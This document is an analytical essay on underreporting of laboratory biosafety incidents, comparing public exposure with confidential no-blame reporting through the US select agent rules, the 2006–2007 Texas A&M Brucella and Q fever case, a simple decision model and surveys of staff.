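# Public exposure and confidential no-blame reporting of laboratory incidents

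## Laboratory incidents, who hears of them, and what a report costs

A laboratory incident is an event in which containment or a safety procedure fails, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet or a needle through a glove, whether or not anyone is harmed. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through work in a laboratory, and it sometimes spreads from the worker to other people. Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, describe a worldwide review of reports published between 2000 and 2021, which found 309 people with such infections and 16 escapes of a pathogen from its facility. The reviewers thought the published infections were probably a tiny fraction of the real number. Nearly 70 percent of the known causes were procedural errors, which laboratories can correct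 if they hear of them.

Underreporting is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that people report, and there are two competing remedies for it. Under public exposure, outsiders such as journalists or campaign groups disclose an incident, or an authority publishes it and names the institution. Under confidential, non-punitive ("no-blame") reporting, staff report to a body that knows who they are but may not reveal their identities, and nobody is punished for what they report. If a report is anonymous rather than confidential, even the recipient does not know who sent it. Pilots in the United States have had a confidential system for decades, while pathogen laboratories there have mostly gone without one. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a similar choice between public exposure and confidential reporting.

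Usage of these words varies. *Biological Laboratories* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, arranges safety events as a pyramid. Hazards, such as a bad procedure that has not yet gone wrong, form the base. Incidents, which GAO defines as events that could have done serious harm but did not, come next, and accidents are at the top. American guidance sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, BSL-2 for agents of moderate risk, BSL-3 for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 for dangerous and exotic agents with a high risk of life-threatening disease.

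### The route of a needlestick

Suppose that a technician in a BSL-3 laboratory at an American university is injecting a mouse with *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, and the needle goes through the glove into a finger. The bacterium is a select agent, which means it is on the US government's list of pathogens and toxins that threaten public, animal or plant health. At first only the technician knows about the incident. The technician may doubt that the needle broke the skin, or may wash the hand and carry on, and then no one else hears of it.

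A technician who does speak up usually tells the supervisor, the scientist who runs the laboratory. The supervisor can settle the matter inside the group, with some advice on technique and a promise to watch for fever. Ross and Harper also mention senior people who create a culture of fear, in which workers keep quiet to avoid reprisals. The rules for select agents are meant to avoid these problems. HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, explains that anyone with approved access must report a release immediately to the institution's Responsible Official. Every registered institution must have one, and it is often the biosafety officer.

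The biosafety officer has to decide whether the event was a "release", meaning an occupational exposure or a discharge of the agent outside the primary barriers of containment. The Federal Select Agent Program, the regulator, lists needlesticks with contaminated sharps among its examples. An officer in doubt should still report. One who concludes that the needle was clean may only make a note in the institution's own log, and in many laboratories around the world, according to Ross and Harper, the information goes no further than that. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Occupational Health Program* guidance requires the official to report all occupational exposures at once, which in practice means a call, fax or email within 24 hours and a full form within seven days.

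The form goes to one of the two agencies that jointly run the program, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service of the Department of Agriculture. At CDC, staff log the notice, judge whether a release took place, and sometimes inspect the site. They then send the institution a letter with their findings on the causes and the steps it should take, and close the file when its reply satisfies them. Even if everyone has done their job, a second university with the same needles and habits learns of the event only if the agency passes it on, which is why GAO pressed both agencies to share what they learn across the industry.

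### What the law covers and what it keeps secret

Whether a laboratory must report an incident to the federal government depends mainly on the microbe. Anyone who holds a select agent must report its theft, loss or release, including hospital laboratories that find one in a patient's sample but are not registered to keep it. The rules for other pathogens are patchy. Institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for recombinant DNA work must report significant accidents to that agency, and employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, when a worker dies. Otherwise an infection may be reported in a journal, but only if someone recognizes that it came from the laboratory, finds it scientifically interesting, writes it up and gets it past the reviewers. GAO considered releases that infect nobody unlikely to become known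 at all. Most countries do not require any reporting.

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which Congress enacted in 2002, bars federal agencies from disclosing select agent incident notices under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The bar covers "any notification of a release of a listed agent or toxin" and notices of theft and loss. It applies to the health, justice, agriculture and transportation departments, any federal agency to which they pass the information, and federal agencies that hold registrations themselves. It is broader than de-identification, which removes only the details that would show who reported or where. For inspection reports, an agency may withhold only the parts that identify a laboratory or its agents, and only if it determines that disclosure would endanger public health or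 safety. Incident notices are exempt from disclosure under the Act in full, without any such determination.

The secrecy rule has limits. Agencies cannot use it to withhold anything from Congress, and since 2022 the health secretary has had to notify two congressional committees within 72 hours of a report that a federal laboratory has lost or released an agent. If a release outside containment threatens public health, the secretary must alert state and local authorities and, where necessary, the public. Requesters can still get statistics, such as the chart of releases by cause reproduced in *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*, an account of government records by the advocacy group Judicial Watch. The chart lists 138 manipulations outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, 22 failures of protective equipment and 10 "needle sticks or other exposures". The rule binds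 only federal agencies, so a state university may have to open its own files under state law. A request for such records exposed the infections at Texas A&M.

An American select agent report is largely hidden from the public, but it is not a no-blame report, because it goes to the body that can suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration. Breaches of the regulations carry fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. HHS OIG notes that since September 2017 CDC has told laboratories that whether it takes action against them depends partly on the type and severity of the event. CDC seldom uses its heavier powers. In 2024 the select agent program suspended or revoked no registrations, and the one institution it referred for possible fines had broken inventory and record-keeping rules.

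### Two deaths in 2000

In July 2000 a 35-year-old microbiologist at an Alabama hospital died of an infection with *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis and blood poisoning, a day after first going to the emergency department. That December a 52-year-old microbiologist at Michigan's state public health laboratory died of the same infection within about a day of falling ill. CDC's *Laboratory-Acquired Meningococcal Disease* traces both deaths to cultures the microbiologists had handled without a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker. CDC then asked on the email lists of professional societies whether anyone knew of similar cases. It received reports of fourteen more from around the world, covering about 15 years.

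GAO uses this episode to show the harm of not reporting infections, and says that eight of the 14 unreported infections were fatal. The correct number is six, because CDC's count of eight deaths covered all 16 cases, including the two fatal ones in 2000. *Assessing the risk of laboratory-acquired meningococcal disease* (2005), the later journal paper, gives the same totals as CDC.

Hardly any single laboratory could have seen the pattern in the pooled cases. The Alabama hospital, for example, had not handled another sample of the bacterium in four years. In 15 of the 16 cases, the work took place outside a cabinet. CDC estimated that 13 per 100,000 American microbiologists who handled the bacterium caught the disease each year, compared with 0.2 per 100,000 adults of similar age. Guidelines at the time recommended a cabinet for steps such as centrifuging and grinding, but less was known about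 the risk of the routine work that most of the victims had been doing.

GAO argues, plausibly, that earlier reports might have prevented the two deaths, but the episode is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. *Neisseria meningitidis* is not a select agent, so the select agent rules would not have required a report. Relias Media's *Meningitis deaths spark concerns for workers* records that the Michigan victim, whom her department described as careful, had noticed nothing unusual, so she had no incident to report. The people who knew of the other 14 cases told CDC when it asked. Publication alone also does not change how people work in the laboratory. CDC had described laboratory cases in California and Massachusetts as early as 1991, yet when it investigated a later worker's death from the same bacterium, it again found open-bench work, for which OSHA issued three citations that it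 classed as serious.

### Exposure or confidentiality

Judicial Watch and other campaign groups that file records requests act on the view that outsiders have to force laboratories to disclose incidents, as do many journalists and some members of Congress. They argue that managers weigh safety against money and speed, and that a laboratory that can handle its accidents privately has little reason to spend more on preventing them. In their view, publicity gives managers a stronger reason to be careful. It also informs the neighbors, who bear part of the risk and have no other way to judge whether anyone fixed the problem.

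GAO and much of the safety-reporting literature it reviewed take the other side. GAO says that blaming individuals fails to prevent the next accident and makes workers less willing to describe the conditions that led to the last one. Its example is hospitals that, instead of punishing staff for giving the wrong drug, used their reports to change how drugs were labeled and stored. The changes protected patients from mistakes by all staff, including those who had never reported anything. On this view, public exposure leads laboratories to hide incidents. GAO cites fear of stigma, punishment, lost funding and bad publicity as reasons for not reporting, and surveys of laboratory staff find similar ones. Ross and Harper find the same reluctance among governments, since no country wants to be listed as a "hotspot" for laboratory leaks.

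Both sides could be right about different people. Fear of publicity may lead a director to buy better equipment and a technician to keep quiet about a needlestick injury. The disagreement is partly over which effect is larger and partly over whether publicity punishes having an incident or hiding one.

### A simple model of the decision

A small model makes that last distinction easier to see. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *b* be the benefit of reporting to the person who decides, *R* the cost of reporting, *q* the chance that a hidden event comes out anyway, and *C* the cost to that person if it does. Reporting is worth *b* − *R*, and silence is worth −*qC*. The person therefore reports when

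*b* + *qC* > *R*.

If *b* = 1, *C* = 20 and *R* = 5, the condition becomes 1 + 20*q* > 5, so the person reports only if *q* is greater than 0.2. A near miss leaves no patient and often no witness. If its *q* is 0.01, the left side is 1.2, and the person reports only if *R* is below 1.2. Harsher penalties for concealment hardly help, because they are multiplied by such a small *q*. With *R* still at 5, *C* would have to rise from 20 to more than 400 before the person reported.

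The table uses the same *b* and *C* for three events. *R* is 8 for a system that publishes reports with the institution's name and 1 for a confidential no-blame system.

| Event | *q* | *b* + *qC* | *R* = 5 | *R* = 8 | *R* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss with no witness | 0.01 | 1.2 | hidden | hidden | reported |
| Needlestick that a colleague saw | 0.25 | 6 | reported | hidden | reported |
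| Infection that needs hospital care | 0.6 | 13 | reported | reported | reported |

Exposing concealment raises *q*. When a journalist uncovers an infection that a university failed to report, every other university has to raise its estimate of the chance of being caught, and some events just below the threshold move above it. Publishing the reports themselves raises *R*, which pushes events back below the threshold. A newspaper story can easily raise both if readers remember the accident but forget who admitted it. The model also suggests that exposure works best for infections, which are hard to hide, and that lowering *R* is the main way to get near misses reported.

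The model leaves out a good deal. GAO observes that workers usually fear punishment less for near misses, since nobody was harmed, so *R* should be lower for near misses than for infections. A technician who has just been stuck with a dangerous bacterium needs treatment, which raises *b*. The supervisor and the biosafety officer each have their own *b*, *q*, *C* and *R*, and the report can stop with either of them. Above all, the model takes the incident as given, so it does not account for the possibility that fear of publicity makes laboratories more careful and reduces the number of incidents.

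### Why report counts are hard to read

The number of reports depends on how many incidents occur and what share of them people report. If a laboratory has 100 incidents and its staff report one in five, they file 20 reports. Staff at a far safer laboratory with 25 incidents also file 20 if they report four in five. A rise in reports can therefore mean that more incidents occurred or that people reported a larger share of them.

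The American figures have this problem throughout. HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments, told Congress that they had received 83 reports of theft, loss or release from February 2003 to the end of 2006, about 21 a year, and had confirmed five releases. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases and nine of losses. Laboratories are unlikely to have become 13 times as dangerous. CDC attributed the growth up to 2018 to better awareness of the reporting rules, and the number of registered institutions has mostly declined since 2015. Of the 273 release reports, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a sample only after they have handled it. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill, which is consistent with people now reporting smaller events but does not prove it.

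A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 registered institutions reported nothing from 2013 through 2015, and CDC worried that institutions that did not report might be riskier than those that reported regularly. When OIG surveyed 21 institutions, seven had never filed a report. OIG found no evidence that these seven were hiding anything, but it did not verify their answers. They averaged three laboratories, compared with nine at the institutions that had reported, so they had fewer opportunities for incidents. The inspectors general of the two departments run confidential channels through which anyone can raise a concern about select agents, and these have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. There may be few concerns to report, or few people may know about the channels or trust them.

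Counts also change when the counting method or the rules change. Ross and Harper compare the 309 published infections from 2000 to 2021 with nearly 4,000 that earlier studies had gathered up to 1976. They warn against reading a trend into the difference, because key earlier studies also asked laboratory staff directly about unpublished accidents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), three species of *Brucella* left the list on January 16, 2025. Laboratories had identified them in well over 200 samples the year before. Exposures to these species no longer count as select agent releases, so the total may well fall in later years even if no laboratory has become safer.

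## Texas A&M, 2006 to 2008: infections exposed by a records request

On February 9, 2006, a microbiologist at Texas A&M University cleaned an aerosol chamber, a metal box researchers use to infect animals with a mist of bacteria. The experiment had used *Brucella*, a select agent that causes brucellosis, a fever that can affect the nervous system in severe cases. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives the fullest account of what followed. The microbiologist had a doctorate and had run a BSL-2 laboratory for five years, but she normally worked with tuberculosis bacteria and was there only because she knew how to operate the chamber. She had no federal approval to handle *Brucella* and no training in its particular risks, and her protective glasses did not fit tightly.

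She fell ill more than six weeks later. Her doctor, who did not know what she worked with, thought she had flu. When a specialist found an unidentified microbe in her blood, she remembered the chamber. The state laboratory confirmed *Brucella* on April 16. She told the university, which did not tell CDC, although the select agent rules required it to report at once.

By then Texas A&M already had another unreported case on file. On April 3 a hospital had telephoned a professor and the university's biosafety officer to say that three of the professor's laboratory workers had tested positive for *Coxiella burnetii*, the select agent that causes Q fever. The Sunshine Project, the watchdog group that exposed the affair, revealed the call in a press release, *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*. The positive results were raised titers, meaning higher levels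 of antibodies in the blood. A raised titer suggests that someone has been exposed to the microbe, but not when or where. Only about half of the people infected with *C. burnetii* feel ill, and the university later said that none of the three workers had felt ill.

The Sunshine Project was a nonprofit group in Austin that monitored biodefense research, and its director, Edward Hammond, had filed more than 1,000 requests for laboratory records. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), the group was reviewing laboratories that hoped to host a planned national biodefense facility. GAO attributes the discovery to chance, because the group noticed the lapse while reading documents about something else, which it had obtained under Texas's freedom-of-information law. According to the website OpEdNews, on April 10, 2007, the university released e-mails that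 showed it had not reported the *Brucella* infection. The university then notified CDC a year late.

### Why CDC's inspectors had missed the infections

CDC inspectors made a routine visit to campus on February 22, 2006, thirteen days after the microbiologist cleaned the chamber. Nobody there knew anything had gone wrong. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* reports that one employee was home sick during the inspection, but the microbiologist was still well according to GAO's dates. The Q fever results arrived almost six weeks after the inspectors left. Even a much more thorough inspection would probably have missed both cases.

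The university's files had contained the evidence since April 2006, but CDC normally inspected each laboratory only once every three years. At a hearing in October 2007, members of Congress asked why an activist group had found the infections when the regulator had not. A GAO official answered that inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007). Texas A&M had also failed to tell CDC that it was making aerosols of *Brucella*, so the inspectors had no reason to check the training or the risk assessment for that work.

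Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, was more critical. He told the same hearing that routine inspections had also missed a researcher's needlestick with *Brucella* in 2004, poor ventilation around the aerosol chamber, and people who handled select agents without clearance. Of these, at least the needlestick could have been found in February 2006. CDC may have had too few people. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of BSL-3 laboratories under its select agent oversight grew from 415 to 1,362, while its inspectors increased from 25 to 28 and its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. GAO found that nobody had evaluated how this affected the quality of inspections.

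CDC inspectors returned on April 16, 2007, and on April 20 the agency stopped all work with *Brucella* at the university. The inspectors also came across the clinical records with the raised Q fever titers, and the university filed the missing report on April 24. The Sunshine Project did not get the documents on those three workers until June 25, after what it described as a long fight. The records request was therefore decisive in exposing the first infection, while CDC learned of the Q fever results through the inspection that the request had set off.

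### The suspension and the fine

On June 30, 2007, CDC suspended all select agent work at Texas A&M. The order stopped work at five laboratories and affected 120 employees, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007). A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad order. A large team investigated on campus for most of a week in July, and CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) summarizes the resulting 21-page report. Researchers had run experiments that CDC had not approved, and people without approval had access to select agents on at least seven occasions. Three vials were missing, staff wore protective clothing outside the laboratory, and the aerosol chamber opened directly into the room where people worked. CDC also found raised Q fever titers in 17 percent of the staff who had been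 in the laboratories that studied the Q fever bacterium, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M*.

The university said in its defense that it had thought only a confirmed illness was reportable. Its later conduct makes this easier to believe, though not more reassuring. After the infections became public, it began to report every raised titer. Then it started to doubt these results, because one worker had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present and another claimed to have been exposed to it many years before. By the time of GAO's review, the university had stopped reporting raised titers unless symptoms followed, even though CDC considered that a violation. Hammond had testified in 2007 that Texas A&M was now a model of openness, so either the improvement did not last or it did not extend to ambiguous cases.

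In September 2007 the university offered to pay a fine of $10,000, and in February 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million. Until then most fines for select agent violations had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to Katsnelson, in *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, though one university had been fined $450,000 for shipping anthrax incorrectly. The new president of Texas A&M, Elsa Murano, said she had proposed the large sum to get the research going again. She put biodefense at 1 percent of the university's $570 million in annual research spending, so the fine equaled about two months of biodefense spending. By then the research had been at a standstill for almost eight months, and two senior research officials had resigned. In CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), Hammond doubts that a million dollars is much of a deterrent and says the publicity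 was "the heaviest price".

The reason for the fine is less clear. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the inspector general's record of penalties, lists 13 allegations, which the university formally contested. The last is failure to report exposures, and another is failure to investigate the three raised titers. The rest concern approvals, training, security plans, inventories and access logs. A director at another university could read the list as a warning against concealment, but also as a reason to keep quiet, since any report might bring in inspectors who would find a dozen other problems.

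### Whether other laboratories reported more

Hammond told Congress that the case had prompted a spike in reports from other laboratories. His evidence came mostly from Texas, where he had found at least seven reports to CDC in 2007. Two universities, in San Antonio and Houston, sent him accident reports that they had filed after the case became public. Both said they had no record of any earlier incident with the agents in question, even a false alarm. Hammond conceded that this was ambiguous, since the two might have started to report, might have been withholding older files, or might never have written accidents down before. The University of Texas at Austin, however, admitted that over seven years it had failed to report 10 of 13 accidents that required federal notification, according to Inside Higher Ed.

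National figures are a better test than a few universities in one state. In 2012, three CDC officials, Henkel, Miller and Weyant, published the first full account of select agent reports in *Applied Biosafety*. CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) gives their totals as 16 reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010. The reports to Congress that CDC (2017) released to a records requester cover the years between, but their totals differ slightly from those of Henkel and colleagues, and they combine the first four years.

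| Period | Reports of theft, loss or release | Laboratory workers with a confirmed infection |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to December 2006 | 83 | 7 |
| 2007 | 71 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 (from 154 forms) | 1 |
| 2009 | 243 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 2 |
| 2011 | 247 | 1 |

The jump in 2007 is the best evidence that exposure raised reporting. Laboratories filed 71 reports that year, almost as many as in the previous four years together, and they did so before CDC issued any new guidance. The timing within the year also fits. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing*, an Associated Press story based on the confidential reports, counts 36 accidents and lost shipments through August. If the two counts are comparable, laboratories filed about as many reports in the last four months, after the suspension, as in the first eight. However, the effect is smaller than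 it looks, because six of the 71 reports came from a single institution that HHS referred to its inspector general, evidently Texas A&M, and one of those six appears to be the *Brucella* infection of 2006.

Henkel and colleagues explain the longer rise differently. They credit CDC's outreach and education, including guidance from early 2008 that worked through example incidents and explained which ones to report. GAO dates the guidance to January 18, while a list of notices in the National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram* gives February 27 for its posting and June 2010 for a batch of further examples. Weyant headed the CDC division that did the outreach, so this is a regulator's view of its own work, but the figures give it some support. The largest increase came in 2009, when the guidance was a year old and the Sunshine Project had closed. The share of forms that described something not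 reportable at all fell from about a quarter in 2008 to an eighth in 2009 and 2 percent in 2010, as one would expect if laboratories were learning the definition. (The total for 2008 leaves such forms out and the later totals include them, so the like-for-like increase from 2008 to 2009 is from 154 to 243.)

The Texas A&M case helped to produce the official outreach, so fear of exposure and outreach are not fully separate explanations. Publicity may have had more effect by embarrassing CDC than by frightening laboratories. When GAO auditors raised the confusion over what counts as an exposure, the point on which the university and CDC had disagreed, CDC officials said they were drafting guidance. At the 2007 hearing, Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, said the agency needed to interview more people during inspections and give laboratories more training material.

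A third part of the rise came from unregistered laboratories, mostly clinical and diagnostic ones, which sent in slightly more than half of the reports in 2009 and 2010. These laboratories had no biodefense program for a campaign group to attack. Their reports seem to have increased because more of them learned of a rule that many had not known about.

Without them, about 120 reports remain for 2010, still about seven times the 2004 figure of at most 16. But the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC more than tripled by 2008. If registered laboratories as a whole grew at a similar rate, reports per laboratory only about doubled. After this crude adjustment, the rise from 16 to 269 reports is small enough that fear, guidance or both could plausibly explain it.

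Henkel and colleagues counted 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, none of them fatal and none passed on to anyone else. There were one or two a year both before and after the scandal. If laboratories had become 17 times as dangerous, infections should have multiplied too, so most of the increase in reports must consist of smaller events that laboratories had previously kept to themselves or had not recognized as reportable.

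The same 11 infections cannot show whether anyone became safer. At one or two infections a year, even a halving of the risk would be indistinguishable from chance variation. The count also depends on reporting, and Texas A&M had left a confirmed infection unreported for a year. If universities hid fewer infections after 2007, the count could have stayed flat while infections actually fell. Henkel and colleagues were reassured by a rate of 1.6 infections per 10,000 authorized workers, against 16 to 22 occupational illnesses per 10,000 in scientific research generally. But this compares infections with a short list of microbes to work-related illness of every kind.

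### Companies that left the system

The national series does not suggest that exposure reduced reporting of select agent incidents, but an earlier Sunshine Project campaign shows how pressure can lead to fewer records. Institutions that take National Institutes of Health (NIH) money for recombinant DNA work must have a biosafety committee, a local panel that reviews the research, and must release its minutes on request. Many companies had registered such committees voluntarily. In November 2006 the Sunshine Project complained to the NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to release their minutes.

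Hammond reported the results the following autumn. Eight companies provided at least some minutes. Seventeen withdrew or deactivated their registration and provided nothing. Five said the requests had never reached them, one said its research had stopped, and nine cases were still unanswered. Texas A&M could not withdraw so easily, because under the select agent rules it could escape the duty to report only by giving up the microbes and the research money that came with them.

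Universities that could not leave sometimes did the minimum. Utah State's committee held its first meeting, an emergency session, after Hammond asked for its minutes. The university gave members a list of 48 projects that the committee had supposedly approved before it existed. Hammond had also sent the National Institutes of Health about 150 written complaints, which he admitted had done little to improve the system. The agency had no regulatory powers and, as far as he could find, had never suspended an institution's funding over its committee. The Texas A&M disclosure reached a regulator that could close laboratories, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

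### The argument over publicity

Hammond argued that public scrutiny would make laboratories work more carefully, as well as catch offenders. In his experience, security did not justify secrecy, because blacking out room numbers and details of locks was enough to protect the microbes. CDC had withheld much more than that, refusing to confirm or deny that its report on Texas A&M existed while newspapers had the text on their websites. Hammond also distrusted clean records, and asked how a major research university could have "not a single piece of paper about an accident or a near-miss".

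Many scientists thought the reaction was out of proportion to the danger. CDC (2007) said that none of the releases it had confirmed in four years had threatened the public. Ronald Atlas, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, agreed that there were more incidents than anyone would like, but asked in Inside Higher Ed what headlines achieve when the public is not at risk. He wanted laboratories to report first to local or state health authorities, who could judge the danger. The Register (2007) quotes Ronald Kendall of Texas Tech complaining that when one university makes a mistake "we're all lumped together". Stanley Lemon, who directed a large high-containment laboratory in Galveston, told The Dallas Morning News (*A&M lab employee lacked clearance in bioagent case*, 2007) that exposures were very rare and mostly not reportable.

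Lemon's reassurance rested partly on records that the Texas A&M case had just shown to be incomplete. Kendall's complaint matters more for reporting, because if one university's concealment brings suspicion on all of them, a laboratory that has always reported honestly gets little credit for it. Atlas's objection overlooks laboratory workers, who bear most of the risk and can learn from an accident that never endangered their neighbors. That is a reason to share the details of an accident, but not necessarily to name the institution. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago, later suggested to CIDRAP News that regulators should separate laboratory exposures from thefts and losses, because treating exposures as occupational accidents would encourage people to report them.

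At the 2007 hearing, Texas A&M's interim president, Ed Davis, and Representative Michael Burgess of Texas called for no-fault reporting for both employees and managers, and Burgess pointed to its success in aviation. The Texas A&M case is weak support for their proposal, because the microbiologist told the university once she had a diagnosis and the people above her did not pass the report on. A promise not to punish staff would not have changed that. Protection for managers might have helped if they kept quiet out of fear, but the university said it had misunderstood the rule. GAO blamed a culture that was reluctant to be open about problems, both inside the university and with the regulator, and its experts thought that only the institution's leaders, under steady pressure from the regulator, could change it.

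## What laboratory staff say stops them reporting

Texas A&M said it had misunderstood the rule on exposures, and nobody outside the university could tell whether fear had also played a part. Researchers and auditors have since asked laboratory workers, biosafety officers and institutions what discourages reporting. Their answers suggest four main deterrents: blame by a superior, sanctions on the institution, paperwork, and publicity. Publicity matters most for the choice between public exposure and confidential reporting, but the studies covered it least.

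### How much staff leave unreported

In *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025) compared workers' accounts of accidents with their employer's records. They invited 134 animal handlers at a Brazilian institute that breeds laboratory animals, and 53 took part. The workers described 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019 and thought they had reported 18 of them. Only 16 of the 29 were in the official records, so 13 (45 percent) were missing. The records included only two of the four bites and none of the five scratches, although both kinds of injury can pass an infection from animal to handler. Some of the other accidents were falls and crushed fingers, which have little to do with containment.

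*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* found that 89 of 116 staff in a national survey had had an incident such as a spill or a sharps injury, and that 63 percent of the 89 had reported it. That share is surprisingly high given that only 22 percent of the staff worked at a facility with a reporting mechanism. Many of those who reported an incident may have done so by telling a supervisor.

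The largest recent study is of nurses, who face the same needlesticks as laboratory workers but in a different workplace. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 872 nurses at an infectious disease hospital in China, 79 percent of those eligible. Over the previous year, 392 of them had been exposed to a patient's blood or body fluids, and 232 of those 392 (59 percent) had not reported at least one exposure. Of the 747 exposures in total, 373 were missing from the hospital's records. Tang and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 41 earlier studies, which estimated that 60 percent of needlesticks among healthcare workers went unreported.

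All these rates depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone who hid an accident from an employer may hide it from a researcher too, and few people remember a scratch from six years ago, so the true gap is probably wider.

Estimates of how often staff report near misses are little better than guesses. *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, by Manheim, covers 60 biosafety officers contacted through their professional association's mailing list. Only two said that the law required near-miss reports, while 49 described them as an internal policy or a recommended practice. One officer guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5 percent of near misses, but perhaps more than 95 percent of incidents with the most dangerous pathogens. In 63 percent of cases, the officers said that reports did not usually leave the institution.

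*From Survey to Action* (2026) reports that 68 percent of 245 laboratory workers at a large American university said their laboratory documented near misses, but the others were not asked why theirs did not. Official systems do not provide this information either. Canada requires laboratories to report incidents, but *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* says the program has not been able to establish how much goes unreported.

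### Why silence worried CDC

CDC had reason to worry about the 201 of 275 registered institutions that reported no incidents from 2013 through 2015. Spills and needlesticks are common in laboratory work, so it would be surprising for a large facility to go three years without one, though a small facility plausibly could. Any institutions that were hiding incidents were also missing CDC's advice on how to prevent more. CDC therefore asked the inspector general to investigate.

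In March and April 2017, HHS OIG sent a web survey to 22 institutions, chosen by judgment rather than at random from 75 that had gone through a renewal inspection in 2015. It used 21 of the replies because one institution had left the program. Ten of the 21 had reported events in the three years in question, about four each, for an average of 1.9 reports per institution across all 21. Eleven had reported nothing, compared with the three or so (*e*^−1.9, or 15 percent) expected if all 21 had faced the same risk and events had occurred at random.

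Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Three of the seven institutions that had never filed a report worked at no higher than BSL-2, one only stored its agents, and the seven had fewer laboratories on average. The rest of the difference could come from better practice or concealment, and the figures cannot distinguish between the two.

The inspector general found no evidence of underreporting, but its check was weak. It reviewed CDC's inspection results for 2013 to 2015 and found that inspectors had cited none of the seven for failing to report. Inspectors can easily miss a hidden incident, however, as they had at Texas A&M. The only other evidence was what the institutions told the inspector general's office, which imposes fines for select agent violations. The sample also overrepresented institutions that report. About half of it had reported nothing in the three years, compared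 with 73 percent of the whole program.

### Blame by a superior

For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents in BSL-2 laboratories, and five aviation workers for comparison. Twelve of the 15 said that people at their organization reported only serious incidents. Two had managers who encouraged reports, and one had no reporting system. Those who did not report incidents feared blame, stigma, a reputation for clumsiness and losing their jobs.

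One interviewee described a colleague who was taking HIV samples out of liquid nitrogen without safety goggles when the vials burst and drops went into the colleague's eyes. The colleague feared a scolding, hesitated even to tell the supervisor, and reported the accident only after the interviewee had argued at length for it. In the model given earlier, the need for treatment raises the benefit of reporting, but in this case even the risk of HIV was barely enough to get the accident reported.

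These vivid accounts come from a small sample of 20 people, all from Vijayan's own network. The laboratory workers were asked directly whether reporting involved fear, which may have prompted some of them to mention it.

The nurses gave similar reasons. Of the 232 who had left an exposure unreported, 45 percent said that fear of blame, or of seeming careless, had mattered very much or extremely. Forty-two percent feared damage to an appraisal, contract or promotion, and 40 percent worried that colleagues or managers would find out. Tang and colleagues also found that nurses without a permanent contract were 30 percent more likely to have left an exposure unreported, after adjusting for age, rank, night shifts and several other factors. This finding does not rely on stated motives, and it would be expected if people with less secure jobs have more to fear, though temporary staff may differ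 in ways that the adjustment missed.

In Manheim's survey, 49 of the 60 biosafety officers (82 percent) also agreed that disincentives keep laboratory workers from reporting. Twenty-five of those 49 named fear of losing a job, and 24 named social pressure. They were describing other people's motives, though, and only about 9 percent of the officers the survey might have reached replied. The counts for each deterrent may be too low, because 16 of the 60 ticked just one box on the questions about motives, perhaps not realizing that they could tick several.

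Not all staff fear blame. In a University of Maryland survey (2021), 82 percent of participants agreed that safety mistakes were an opportunity to learn rather than to find fault. Staff may answer their own university more politely than they would an outsider, but politeness alone probably does not explain so large a majority.

### Sanctions on the institution

Biosafety officers and laboratory heads have to think about the whole institution. Ten of the 21 institutions in the HHS OIG survey named an actual or potential obstacle to reporting, and eight of the ten named fear of the consequences. Five mentioned punishment and four mentioned a damaged reputation. One wanted the regulator to "decriminalize" the process and drop what it saw as a "guilty first" attitude. These answers are more believable than the denials of concealment, because an institution gains nothing by telling the office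 that fines it that it is afraid of fines. But naming a potential obstacle is not an admission of concealment.

Of the 49 biosafety officers who saw disincentives to reporting, 29 named loss of funding, more than named any other disincentive. Losing funding would affect everyone in a laboratory, so a technician's colleagues also have a reason to want an incident kept quiet.

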